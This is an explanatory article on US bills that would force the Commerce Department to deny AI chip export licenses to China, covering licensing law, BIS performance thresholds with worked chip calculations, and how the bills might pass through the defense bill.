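# Bills requiring the United States to deny AI chip export licenses to China for a set period

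## How does the United States license AI chip sales to China?

Since December 2025, members of the US Congress have introduced several bills to stop the Commerce Department from licensing sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. These chips are used in data centers to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia is the leading seller. Companies already need a government license to ship them to China, but the officials who grant or refuse licenses wrote the standards they apply and can change them.

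Each bill would require Commerce to deny licenses to export chips above a stated performance level to China and certain other countries. It would also write that level into law and bar Commerce from relaxing it for a set period. The period is 30 months in the SAFE Chips Act, the earliest of the bills. It is at least 18 months in the current AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, a news report of December 4, 2026. The AI OVERWATCH Act now has a real chance of becoming law because congressional leaders have agreed to put it in the annual defense bill.

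### Who decides

The Commerce Department licenses AI chip exports because the chips are dual-use goods, meaning commercial products that also have military uses. The State Department licenses weapons, and the Treasury administers restrictions that come from sanctions. The Congressional Research Service explains this division among the three departments in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

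The Commerce Department gets its power over AI chip exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under the act, the Secretary of Commerce acts "on behalf of the President" and consults the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary keeps the list of controlled goods, requires licenses for them, attaches conditions, and can suspend or revoke a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency inside Commerce, writes the rules and decides license applications. The Defense Department has a large part in evaluating the applications.

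The performance limits for AI chips are in BIS rules, not in ECRA, so a president can change chip policy toward China by having Commerce revise the rules. Unlike earlier export control laws, ECRA has no expiration date, so Congress doesn't have to renew it.

### What officials do with an application

A license requirement means only that a seller needs government approval before shipping. The chance of approval depends on the license review policy, which is the standard officials use to judge that type of application.

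Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular chip, buyer and use without presuming an answer. Under a presumption of denial, they start out expecting to refuse, but BIS can still grant the license if the applicant gives them a reason to. Under a mandatory denial, officials must refuse the license if the chip and destination fit the description in the law, however reputable the buyer and whatever the president would prefer.

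A presumption of denial works partly by keeping companies from applying for licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one group of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The bureau expected 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

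ECRA already makes denial mandatory in some cases. The Secretary "shall deny" an application if the activity would make a material contribution to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or a few other things. Officials have to judge what counts as a material contribution. The chip bills would leave them less room for judgment because they mostly use numbers that anyone can work out from a manufacturer's datasheet.

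### How the rules measure a chip

Every item on Commerce's control list has a code, its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are in ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them are in 4A090. Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends on two measurements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formulas for both.

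Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure of computing power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and most of the computation in neural networks consists of these operations. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length puts the different speeds on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, its highest score counts.

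Performance density relates that power to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable area, in square millimeters, includes logic dies that use modern, non-planar transistors but not the memory. This second measurement covers small but efficient chips because a buyer could otherwise combine several to do the work of a large one.

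The stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A lower band, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a performance density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92. Neither part covers chips for gaming and other uses outside data centers unless their TPP is at least 4,800.

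Nvidia's H200, the chip at the center of the present dispute, makes a good worked example. In its datasheet, Nvidia (2023) gave the H200's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, with a footnote: "With sparsity." Sparsity is a shortcut that allows the chip to skip some multiplications by zero, and it doubles the headline figure. BIS counts only the dense speed, without the shortcut. Half of 1,979 is 989.5, which agrees with the dense figure of 989 in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. Then:

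TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The dense 8-bit speed gives the same result, because it is twice as high and the numbers are half as long. The die measures 814 square millimeters, according to the table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*. Dividing 15,832 by 814 gives about 19.4, so the H200 is more than three times the 3A090.a threshold on both measurements. Overlooking the footnote would give a TPP of 31,664 instead of 15,832, which matters because the ceiling BIS chose in January 2026 lies between the two.

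### How the limits moved from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the chip controls on October 7, 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Parts of the rule took effect the same day. BIS said it aimed to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), most of which took effect on November 17, 2023. BIS simplified the text of 3A090 and extended the license requirement to more countries to make it harder for buyers to route chips through a third country. Officials were to presume approval of licenses for most of the added countries, but presume denial for China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and any company headquartered in one of those countries, wherever the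 chips were going.

Nvidia kept selling China a slower chip, the H20. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that the H20 needed a license too. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement. ECRA lets Commerce impose a license requirement by "specific notice" to a single company, and Commerce appears to have done that here.

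The restriction lasted about four months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the U.S. government had promised it licenses for the H20, and the government granted some in August. Nvidia reported only about $60 million in sales under those licenses in its annual report.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China. His approval excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the Rubin chips due after them (Fortune, 2025). The government would take a 25 percent cut, up from the 15 percent discussed in August, and Trump planned to treat AMD and Intel the same way, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*.

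BIS turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. (A further rule, in November 2026, dealt with chips in overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies.)

### The January 2026 rule

The rule moved a chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if it had a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and, according to Nvidia, a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, about three quarters of each limit. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples in the rule.

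Meeting the ceilings only gets an application a hearing. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter has to certify a good deal more:

- Sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- The computing power that goes to China and Macau in a given product will not exceed half of what American customers have received in that product since its launch. If a million H200s had gone to American customers, for instance, the cap would be 500,000, and it would rise with further American sales.
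- The chips are not for military use, and the buyer screens its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test each shipment inside the United States before it leaves. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch.

The presumption of denial still applies if an application lacks these certifications, if the chip is at or above either ceiling, or if the chip would reach China from a third country.

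The testing condition probably has a second purpose, which is to let the government collect Trump's 25 percent as a tariff. ECRA's licensing section in the U.S. Code forbids any fee for a license application, which seems to rule out collecting the money that way. But the United States raised its tariffs on chips in the same performance range at the same time, as the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Nvidia's chips come largely from factories in Taiwan, so if they have to enter the United States for testing on their way to China, the government can presumably tax them as imports.

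Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who oversees export controls, defended the new policy in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release (2026). He said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) covers a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. According to that summary, Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for the sales in early 2026, and Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits.

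### Why none of this needed a vote

The executive branch tightened the limits in 2022, 2023 and April 2025, then loosened them in the summer of 2025 and in January 2026. It made all of these changes under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, without a vote in Congress. The law exempts export rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take public comments first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited comments on the 2022 and 2023 rules after issuing them, and issued the January 2026 rule as final with no comment period.

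When companies complained in 2022 that BIS had moved too fast, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. That seems right for a new restriction, but the argument doesn't apply to lifting one, because buyers can't stockpile chips they aren't yet allowed to buy. Kessler's point about changing technology is a better defense of the power to loosen restrictions, because a limit that covers only the most advanced chips one year may cover fairly ordinary ones a few years later.

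Under the bills, the Commerce Department could still tighten the limits at any time, but it would need a new act of Congress to loosen them below the level in the statute during the set period.

### How a chip bill can become law inside the defense bill

Most bills in Congress never reach a final vote, so sponsors try to add their proposals to a larger bill that is expected to pass. They usually choose the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and has passed every year for half a century.

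The House and the Senate each write a version of the defense bill, and negotiators reconcile the two into a single text. Both chambers then vote on the whole text, and the president signs or vetoes all of it. A member who objects only to the chip provisions would have to vote against the entire bill, including its pay raise.

Negotiators can also add provisions that one chamber never passed. Kasanmascheff (2026) reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House version of this year's bill had no chip limits comparable to those in a proposed Senate amendment. In practice, a late addition needs the consent of the party leaders and of the chairs whose committees handle the subject. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last of them to approve the chip measures, on December 3, 2026, according to Eastland's unnamed sources.

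Opponents can use the same stage to remove a measure. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before any went to China. ECRA itself, the law the chip bills would amend, passed as part of the fiscal 2019 defense bill.

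## What does the SAFE Chips Act say, and does its denial end after 30 months?

The SAFE Chips Act (S. 3374) would order the Commerce Department to refuse every license for advanced AI chips bound for China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The order has no end date. Most accounts of the bill mention 30 months, which is how long Commerce would be barred from changing the performance limits that decide which chips count as advanced. If Commerce did nothing after that period, the denials would continue.

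Senators Pete Ricketts (R-Nebraska) and Chris Coons (D-Delaware) led the group that introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Chips Act on December 4, 2025, four days before President Trump announced the H200 sales. U.S. Congress' *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would add one section, 1758A, to ECRA.

### The duty to deny

From the day of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of an "advanced integrated circuit" to the listed countries or to companies based in them. The Secretary would also have to "deny any application for such a license."

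An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the user or use within one foreign country. A Malaysian distributor therefore couldn't lawfully sell its Nvidia chips to a buyer in Shenzhen, and a company in Shanghai couldn't lawfully pass its chips on to another company there.

The bill has to require a license as well as its denial, because without a license requirement a seller can ship without applying, and Commerce has no application to deny. The requirement would probably also override license exceptions, which are standing permissions in Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules to ship certain goods without applying. The bill doesn't mention Notified Advanced Computing and Advanced Computing Authorized, two exceptions that cover some advanced chips and that BIS revised in April 2024. But BIS could hardly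 keep letting a chip ship without a license if the Secretary must require one.

The bill has no waiver, so neither the president nor the Secretary could make an exception in the national interest, for an American company's own data center in Shanghai, or as part of a trade deal. The trade deal is a realistic case because Trump has already bargained with export rules. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post on the day of the bill's introduction said he had delayed a different restriction on Chinese companies by a year, as part of negotiations to get China to put off its controls on rare earth metals.

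The text also has nothing on licenses that Commerce has already issued. Since the duty is to deny applications, a license granted before enactment would apparently stay valid until it expired, unless Commerce chose to revoke it under its existing powers. Commerce had granted some H20 licenses in August 2025, so this was a live question from the start. (Whether a court could make a reluctant Secretary carry out the denials is a separate matter.)

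### Which buyers the bill covers

The bill takes its list of "foreign adversary" countries from a law on military purchases of magnets and tungsten. That law, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lists North Korea, China, Russia and Iran. The bill explicitly adds Hong Kong and Macau.

The bill takes its list of foreign adversaries from a statute, so only Congress could remove China. The sponsors could instead have used the Commerce Department's list, in eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries*, which also includes Cuba and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. But the Secretary of Commerce writes that list and could presumably take a country off it.

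Commerce would have to refuse a license for a buyer in any country if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of the listed countries. For example, Commerce could not license a shipment to an Alibaba data center in Singapore, because Alibaba is headquartered in Hangzhou. BIS rules already use the same headquarters test but do not require denial.

The bill doesn't define "headquarters" or "ultimate parent," so Commerce would have to decide how to treat a company that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore, or a joint venture in which a Chinese company held a large minority stake.

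A bigger gap is that the bill covers shipments of chips but not remote use of them. If a Malaysian company rented computing time at its data center in Malaysia to a customer in Beijing, no chip would go to a Chinese company, and the bill would not apply.

### Which chips count as advanced

A product can fall under the bill in two ways. The first is through the control list. The bill covers any integrated circuit, computer or other product in ECCN 3A090, 4A090 or a "related" entry, and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those products, a phrase it does not define.

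The related entries are probably the nine to which the Bureau of Industry and Security added a ".z" paragraph in October 2023. Those paragraphs identify products that belong in other parts of the control list but contain chips as powerful as those in 3A090.

The second way is through numbers in the bill itself. A chip with at least one digital processing unit counts as advanced if it meets any one of these limits:

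- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2
- a total DRAM bandwidth of at least 4,100 gigabytes per second
- an interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100 gigabytes per second
- a combined DRAM and interconnect bandwidth of at least 5,000 gigabytes per second

The limits on TPP and performance density cover the same range of processors as 3A090.a and 3A090.b combined. The bandwidth limits go further, since neither part of the entry uses bandwidth as a threshold. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because large AI models run on many chips at once. Without the bandwidth limits, a manufacturer could keep a chip's computing power below the TPP limits and still sell it with very fast memory and links.

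The H200 is far above the first limit. Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* concluded that Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, both tailored for China, would be the best processors the two companies could sell there.

The bill exempts chips, and products containing them, that are "not designed or marketed for data centers." The exemption is mainly for gaming hardware. Unlike the exemption in 3A090, it has no upper limit on performance, so Commerce would not have to deny a license for even the fastest gaming chip. BIS could still require a license under its own rules and refuse to grant it, but it could also reverse those decisions.

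The exemption depends on what the manufacturer intended the chip for, regardless of how the buyer uses it, so a buyer could fill a data center with exempt gaming cards. The wording is unclear about a desktop workstation built around a data center chip, because the chip is marketed for data centers but the workstation isn't. Commerce would presumably decide such cases, so the exemption gives officials more discretion than any of the numerical limits do.

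### What happens after 30 months

Starting 30 months after enactment, the Secretary of Commerce could "modify the technical parameters" in the definition of an advanced chip by publishing a notice in the Federal Register. The bill doesn't limit the size of the change, so Commerce could raise the thresholds slightly, or so far that they covered no chip on the market. It would still have to deny licenses for any chip that met the revised definition.

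Under the SAFE Chips Act, officials who wanted to allow sales of more powerful chips would have to take the initiative, get approval from other departments and explain themselves to Congress. If the ban expired automatically instead, opponents of the restrictions could wait for the deadline, and supporters would have to get Congress to act before then.

Descriptions of the bill have blurred the duty to deny licenses with the 30-month wait before the definition can be loosened. The sponsors' summary, *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025), has Commerce denying applications for "not less than 30 months." That is true as a minimum, since nothing could loosen the definition sooner, but readers could take it to mean that the duty itself expires. Bloomberg Law's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) similarly reported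 a halt of "at least 30 months."

The Jerusalem Post first described the bill accurately, as one that would stop the administration from loosening the rules for two and a half years. It then described denials lasting 30 months, followed by a duty to brief Congress on rule changes. Tom's Hardware also treated the restriction as lasting 30 months. A reader of either article could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that sales would resume in 2028 if nobody acted.

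#### The committee vote

Commerce would need a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee before changing the definition. BIS set up this committee in a rule published in the Federal Register (2008) to decide changes to the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other parties that face special license requirements. The committee now also decides who goes on the Military End User List, a similar list for buyers with military ties. It normally judges buyers, but the bill would also have it vote on a definition based on chip performance.

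The members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, "where appropriate," the Treasury, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Commerce is the chair. If each department has one vote, a majority is three with or without the Treasury, so Commerce would need the votes of two other departments.

Under its current rules, the committee can add a company to either list by majority vote, but it needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The bill would require only a majority, even for a change that would allow exports of powerful chips to China, so one objecting department could not block it.

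An outvoted department can currently appeal a decision about either list through two higher interagency boards and then to the president. The committee can only make recommendations on other changes to export rules. The bill would require the committee's approval to change the chip definition, but doesn't mention appeals.

The vote probably wouldn't do much to restrain a president determined to loosen the limits, because the department heads all work for him. It would do more to stop Commerce from acting alone, or to give the Defense and State Departments a chance to object while the president was undecided. The committee also exists only because of a Commerce rule, and the bill doesn't fix its membership. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* shows the same members and voting rules in August 2026, but Commerce could in principle change them.

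#### The briefing to Congress

At least 30 days before publishing a change, the Secretary would have to brief the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The briefing must include:

1. a description of the planned change
2. the date on which Commerce expects to publish it
3. a detailed justification of why it is in the national interest
4. an assessment of how the change, and the sales to China that result, would affect the capabilities of leading Chinese AI companies and alter China's military, cyber or other offensive capabilities
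5. an analysis of how, and how far, the United States would keep its advantage in computing over China

In the fourth item, the drafters assume that a change will lead to sales, so they evidently had looser controls in mind. But any change to the definition under this power, including one that tightens controls, would require the briefing.

Neither committee could veto the change. Members who disliked it would have 30 days to apply pressure or start work on a new law, which the president might well refuse to sign. The bill doesn't require Commerce to publish its assessment, but officials would have to make a specific argument about Chinese military capabilities, and members could question them about it before any chips were sold.

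#### The earliest date for a change

If the bill had become law on the day it was introduced, the 30 months would have ended on Sunday, June 4, 2028, and the first notice could have appeared in the Federal Register on Monday, June 5. The bill does not prevent Commerce from holding the vote and the briefing in advance, so it could have briefed Congress in early May and changed the limits as soon as the period ended.

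The 30 months start at enactment, and Congress has not passed the bill. If it became law in December 2026, the limits could change no earlier than June 2029. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the next administration would decide whether to loosen them. On the original timetable, Trump would have had more than seven months left in office to loosen them himself.

### Could Commerce change the ban sooner?

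The bill fixes its numerical limits for 30 months. It also fixes the method of calculating TPP and performance density, which must follow 3A090 "as in effect on the day before" enactment. Without that phrase, BIS could keep the limit at 4,800 and change the formula so that chips scored lower.

The clause covering products in ECCN 3A090 has no such date, and the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrites that entry fairly often. It replaced the main thresholds in October 2023 and revised 3A090.a again in January 2025. If the clause means 3A090 as it stands at any given time, each revision would change which chips Commerce must refuse to license.

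A chip with a TPP of 2,000, a performance density of 2 and modest bandwidth falls outside both 3A090 and the bill's numerical limits. If BIS lowered the thresholds in 3A090 to include it, the chip would become an advanced integrated circuit under the bill, and Commerce would have to deny licenses for it. BIS would not need to wait 30 months, hold a vote or brief anyone to make this change.

Loosening 3A090, however, would not exempt data center processors from the mandatory denial. The bill covers a chip that either falls under 3A090 or meets the bill's own numerical limits, and those limits cover the same range as 3A090.a and 3A090.b. For example, if BIS raised the 3A090 threshold to a TPP of 21,000, the H200 would drop out of the entry, but the bill would still cover it because its TPP is above 4,800.

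Commerce could apparently widen the ban at any time, but could not narrow it below the numerical limits until the 30 months had passed. It could undo its own additions, since a chip banned only because BIS had revised 3A090 would no longer be banned if BIS reversed the revision.

A company that lost sales to a wider ban could dispute this reading. Its best argument would be that the bill allows changes to the technical parameters only after 30 months, and that rewriting 3A090 is a way of changing them early. I think the wording favors Commerce, because the drafters put a date on the TPP formula but not on the reference to 3A090. Even if the company won, BIS could still require a license for the chip under its ordinary powers and refuse to grant one, though the bill would not require it to refuse.

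Removing servers from 4A090 on the control list is one possible way for BIS to narrow the ban early, but it looks unlikely to work. A seller might argue that a server full of banned chips was then outside the ban, because the bill's numerical limits apply to integrated circuits and it covers whole computers through the control list. But exporting the server also exports the chips inside it, and the data center exemption would hardly need to mention products containing advanced chips if the ban didn't cover such products.

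The bill defines TPP and performance density but not DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so Commerce has more room to interpret the bandwidth limits. Manufacturers often advertise interconnect speed as the sum of the data a chip sends and receives. If Commerce counted only one direction, the figure would halve. That could exempt a chip that the bill covers only because of its interconnect bandwidth, but it wouldn't exempt the H200 or any other chip with a high TPP.

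The undated reference to 3A090 could also cause trouble after the 30 months if officials wanted to loosen the ban. If Commerce raised the bill's TPP limit above the H200's score but left the H200 in 3A090, the bill, read literally, would still require denial because the chip would still be in a listed entry. Commerce would have to remove it from 3A090 as well, which could also end license requirements for shipments to other countries. Commerce would more likely argue that its power over "technical parameters" lets it override the reference to 3A090. The sponsors' summary supports that view, since it describes the executive branch updating the parameters "as it sees fit" after 30 months. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill on how the two parts of the definition fit together.

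### Who sponsored it, and why

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill. Ricketts chairs the Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on East Asia, and Coons is its senior Democrat. The other Republicans were Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, and the other Democrats were Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Andy Kim of New Jersey.

Four more senators joined within about two weeks: Republicans Jim Banks and Dan Sullivan, and Democrats Tim Kaine and Elizabeth Warren. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3374* listed all ten by December 20, 2025, and BillTrack50's *S3374* listed the same ten in February 2026.

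The sponsors wanted to keep America's lead in computing power, which they regard as the main reason the United States is ahead of China in AI. They argue in their summary that China can't make enough good chips and depends on smuggled or legally exported American ones. Ricketts said that denying China the best chips would let American companies innovate and widen that lead. Coons wanted American companies to build the next generation of AI models in the United States. Shaheen put more weight on working with allies, and Kim on Congress's responsibility to strengthen export controls.

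The bill's Republican sponsors presented it as support for Trump. Ricketts spoke of "codifying President Trump's current AI chip limitations," and Cotton of codifying "current administration policy." Reuters was already reporting that the administration was considering H200 sales, so the sponsors had reason to think the policy might not last. After Trump approved the sales, the bill would have overruled his decision.

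Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, called for Congress to pass the bill urgently. He told Reuters that the United States could not dissuade China from trying to end its reliance on American technology, and could only choose whether to sell China the technology that would make this quick and easy. He was answering a point often made by opponents of the controls, that refusing to sell chips pushes China to develop its own.

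Several of the sponsors later backed a second bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. Banks introduced it in the Senate in the spring of 2026, with Warren, Cotton, Ricketts and Shaheen among his cosponsors, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

The SAFE Chips Act appears to have no companion in the House (a matching bill that would let both chambers work on the same text at once). LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB3374* still listed none in June 2026, only House bills on related subjects, including the AI OVERWATCH Act and the RESTRICT Act, which have their own definitions and time limits.

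## Which chips would each bill block?

All three bills would require the Commerce Department to refuse licenses for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip newer than the H200. They differ on slower chips. The SAFE Chips Act and the RESTRICT Act would block the H200, while the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Commerce license it under conditions after an initial period of denial. The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat the H20 the same way, and the RESTRICT Act would probably not block it. The H20 is so close to one of the limits in the SAFE Chips Act that whether the bill would block it depends on how officials count the chip's connections.

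### The limits side by side

U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced as S. 4456 on April 30, 2026, sorts chips into two tiers. The wider tier is "covered" integrated circuits, which Commerce could eventually license. The upper tier is "restricted" integrated circuits, and Commerce would have to refuse every license to export them to a country of concern. The numbers below come from the bill as introduced, and negotiators could change them in the defense bill.

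Representative Gregory Meeks introduced the *RESTRICT Act* (H.R. 6879) in the House on December 18, 2025. It covers data center products classified under 3A090, 4A090 or a ".z" entry "on January 1, 2025," and sets no performance thresholds of its own. The last column of the table therefore gives the thresholds in 3A090, which the Compute Law Blog also lists. They date from October 2023, so they should have applied on that day.

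A chip falls within a column if it reaches any one of the limits there. Bandwidth is in gigabytes per second.

| Measure | SAFE Chips Act | AI OVERWATCH, wider tier | AI OVERWATCH, upper tier | AI OVERWATCH, upper tier, chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 | RESTRICT Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP alone | 4,800 | 4,800 | 21,000 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| TPP with performance density | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | 1,600 with 21 | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 |
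| Memory (DRAM) bandwidth | 4,100 | 1,400 | none | none | none |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1,100 | 1,100 | none | none | none |
| Memory plus interconnect | 5,000 | 1,700 | none | none | none |

The bandwidth limits matter most for inference, which means running a trained AI model. A chip doing inference spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so fast memory can make up for modest computing power. *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, put the H20 about 20 percent ahead of Nvidia's H100 at inference, even though the H100 has more than six times the H20's TPP. The group recommended adding memory bandwidth to the export limits, and the SAFE Chips Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act both do so, at very different levels.

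All three bills also cover products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those in the control list entries. Commerce could use that phrase to block the H20 by arguing that it can do the same inference work as the H100. That argument would be weak under the SAFE Chips Act, because the bill's precise limits would serve little purpose if officials could routinely block chips just below them. It is somewhat stronger under the RESTRICT Act, which sets no numerical limits of its own.

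The reference to 3A090 brings in memory as well as processors, because part c of the entry covers stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package with AI processors. The SAFE Chips Act and the RESTRICT Act would apparently require Commerce to deny licenses for stacks sold separately, at least if they count as designed or marketed for data centers. The AI OVERWATCH Act would put such stacks in the wider tier, so Commerce could license them after the initial period of denial. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, current policy allows the H200 to go to China even though it contains a type of memory that the United States bars from export on its own.

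### How real chips score

The table below applies the limits to seven chips. "Blocked" means that Commerce would have to refuse a license for China.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | SAFE Chips Act | AI OVERWATCH Act | RESTRICT Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | about 4,000 | borderline | wider tier | probably not blocked |
| AMD MI308 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | probably blocked | wider tier | probably not blocked |
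| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | blocked | wider tier | blocked |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | blocked | wider tier, probably | blocked |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | about 28,800 | 3,700 | blocked | upper tier | blocked |
| Nvidia B30A | about 30,000 (estimate) | about 4,000 (estimate) | blocked | upper tier | blocked |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 7,700 | blocked | upper tier | blocked |

The H200 exceeds the SAFE Chips Act's limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. Some accounts put it at nine or ten times the current threshold, which refers to the TPP limit of 1,600 for chips this dense.

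The H200 is below the AI OVERWATCH Act's upper tier on both measures. Its TPP is about 5,000 below the limit of 21,000, and its performance density is 19.4, under the limit of 21.

For the B200, Lenovo Press lists a dense 16-bit speed of 2.25 petaflops, or 2,250 trillion operations per second:

TPP = 2,250 × 16 = 36,000

That puts the chip in the upper tier whatever its other specifications. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the bandwidth of the B200's NVLink connections, which join Nvidia chips to one another, as 1,800 gigabytes per second. Lenovo lists 900, probably because it counted only one direction. The difference would determine whether the B200 exceeded the SAFE Chips Act's interconnect limit, but the bill would block the chip on its TPP alone.

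AMD's MI325X comes much closer to the upper tier. AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* gives its peak speed as 2,614.9 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 20,919, which is 0.4 percent below 21,000. The chip would still enter the upper tier if its performance density reached 21, which would take an applicable die area of 996 square millimeters or less. Its actual area is probably larger. AMD built the closely related MI300X from several dies, and that chip's data sheet lists two manufacturing processes. Both use FinFETs, a type of non-planar transistor, so both sets of dies should count toward the area.

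TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance, and real performance can be much lower. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations per second, less than half of its advertised 1,307. It was slower than the H100 in practice, largely because AMD's software was less mature. Under the bills, the MI300X's TPP would still be based on the advertised figure.

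The same survey lists Intel's Gaudi 3 at roughly 1,800 trillion operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits. Most chips run about half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, but the Gaudi 3 apparently doesn't slow down, so its TPP is about 28,800 at 16 bits. That would put it in the upper tier, above the H200, even though its memory is slower.

Nvidia has published no specifications for the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip for China. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) used press reports to estimate a TPP of 30,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000. If those reports are roughly right, the B30A belongs in the upper tier. Under the RESTRICT Act, a seller might object that no one had classified the B30A on January 1, 2025, because it didn't exist. The more natural reading is that Congress meant to apply the entry as it stood on that date to later chips too.

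Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for its own data centers, would face the same tests. But the Institute for Progress noted that Google generally rents out its chips through the cloud instead of selling them. The license requirements in all three bills apply to moving a chip, not to renting time on one.

### Is the H20 really outside the SAFE Chips Act?

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the October 2023 limits, and the arithmetic shows how closely it did so. The chip performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to the Institute for Progress:

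TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The second line assumes that the H20 has the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H200, which seems right because both are Nvidia Hopper chips. The H20's TPP is 2,368, which is 32 points below the level at which 3A090 would have covered it. The entry covers a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 only if its density is at least 3.2, and the H20's density is 2.9.

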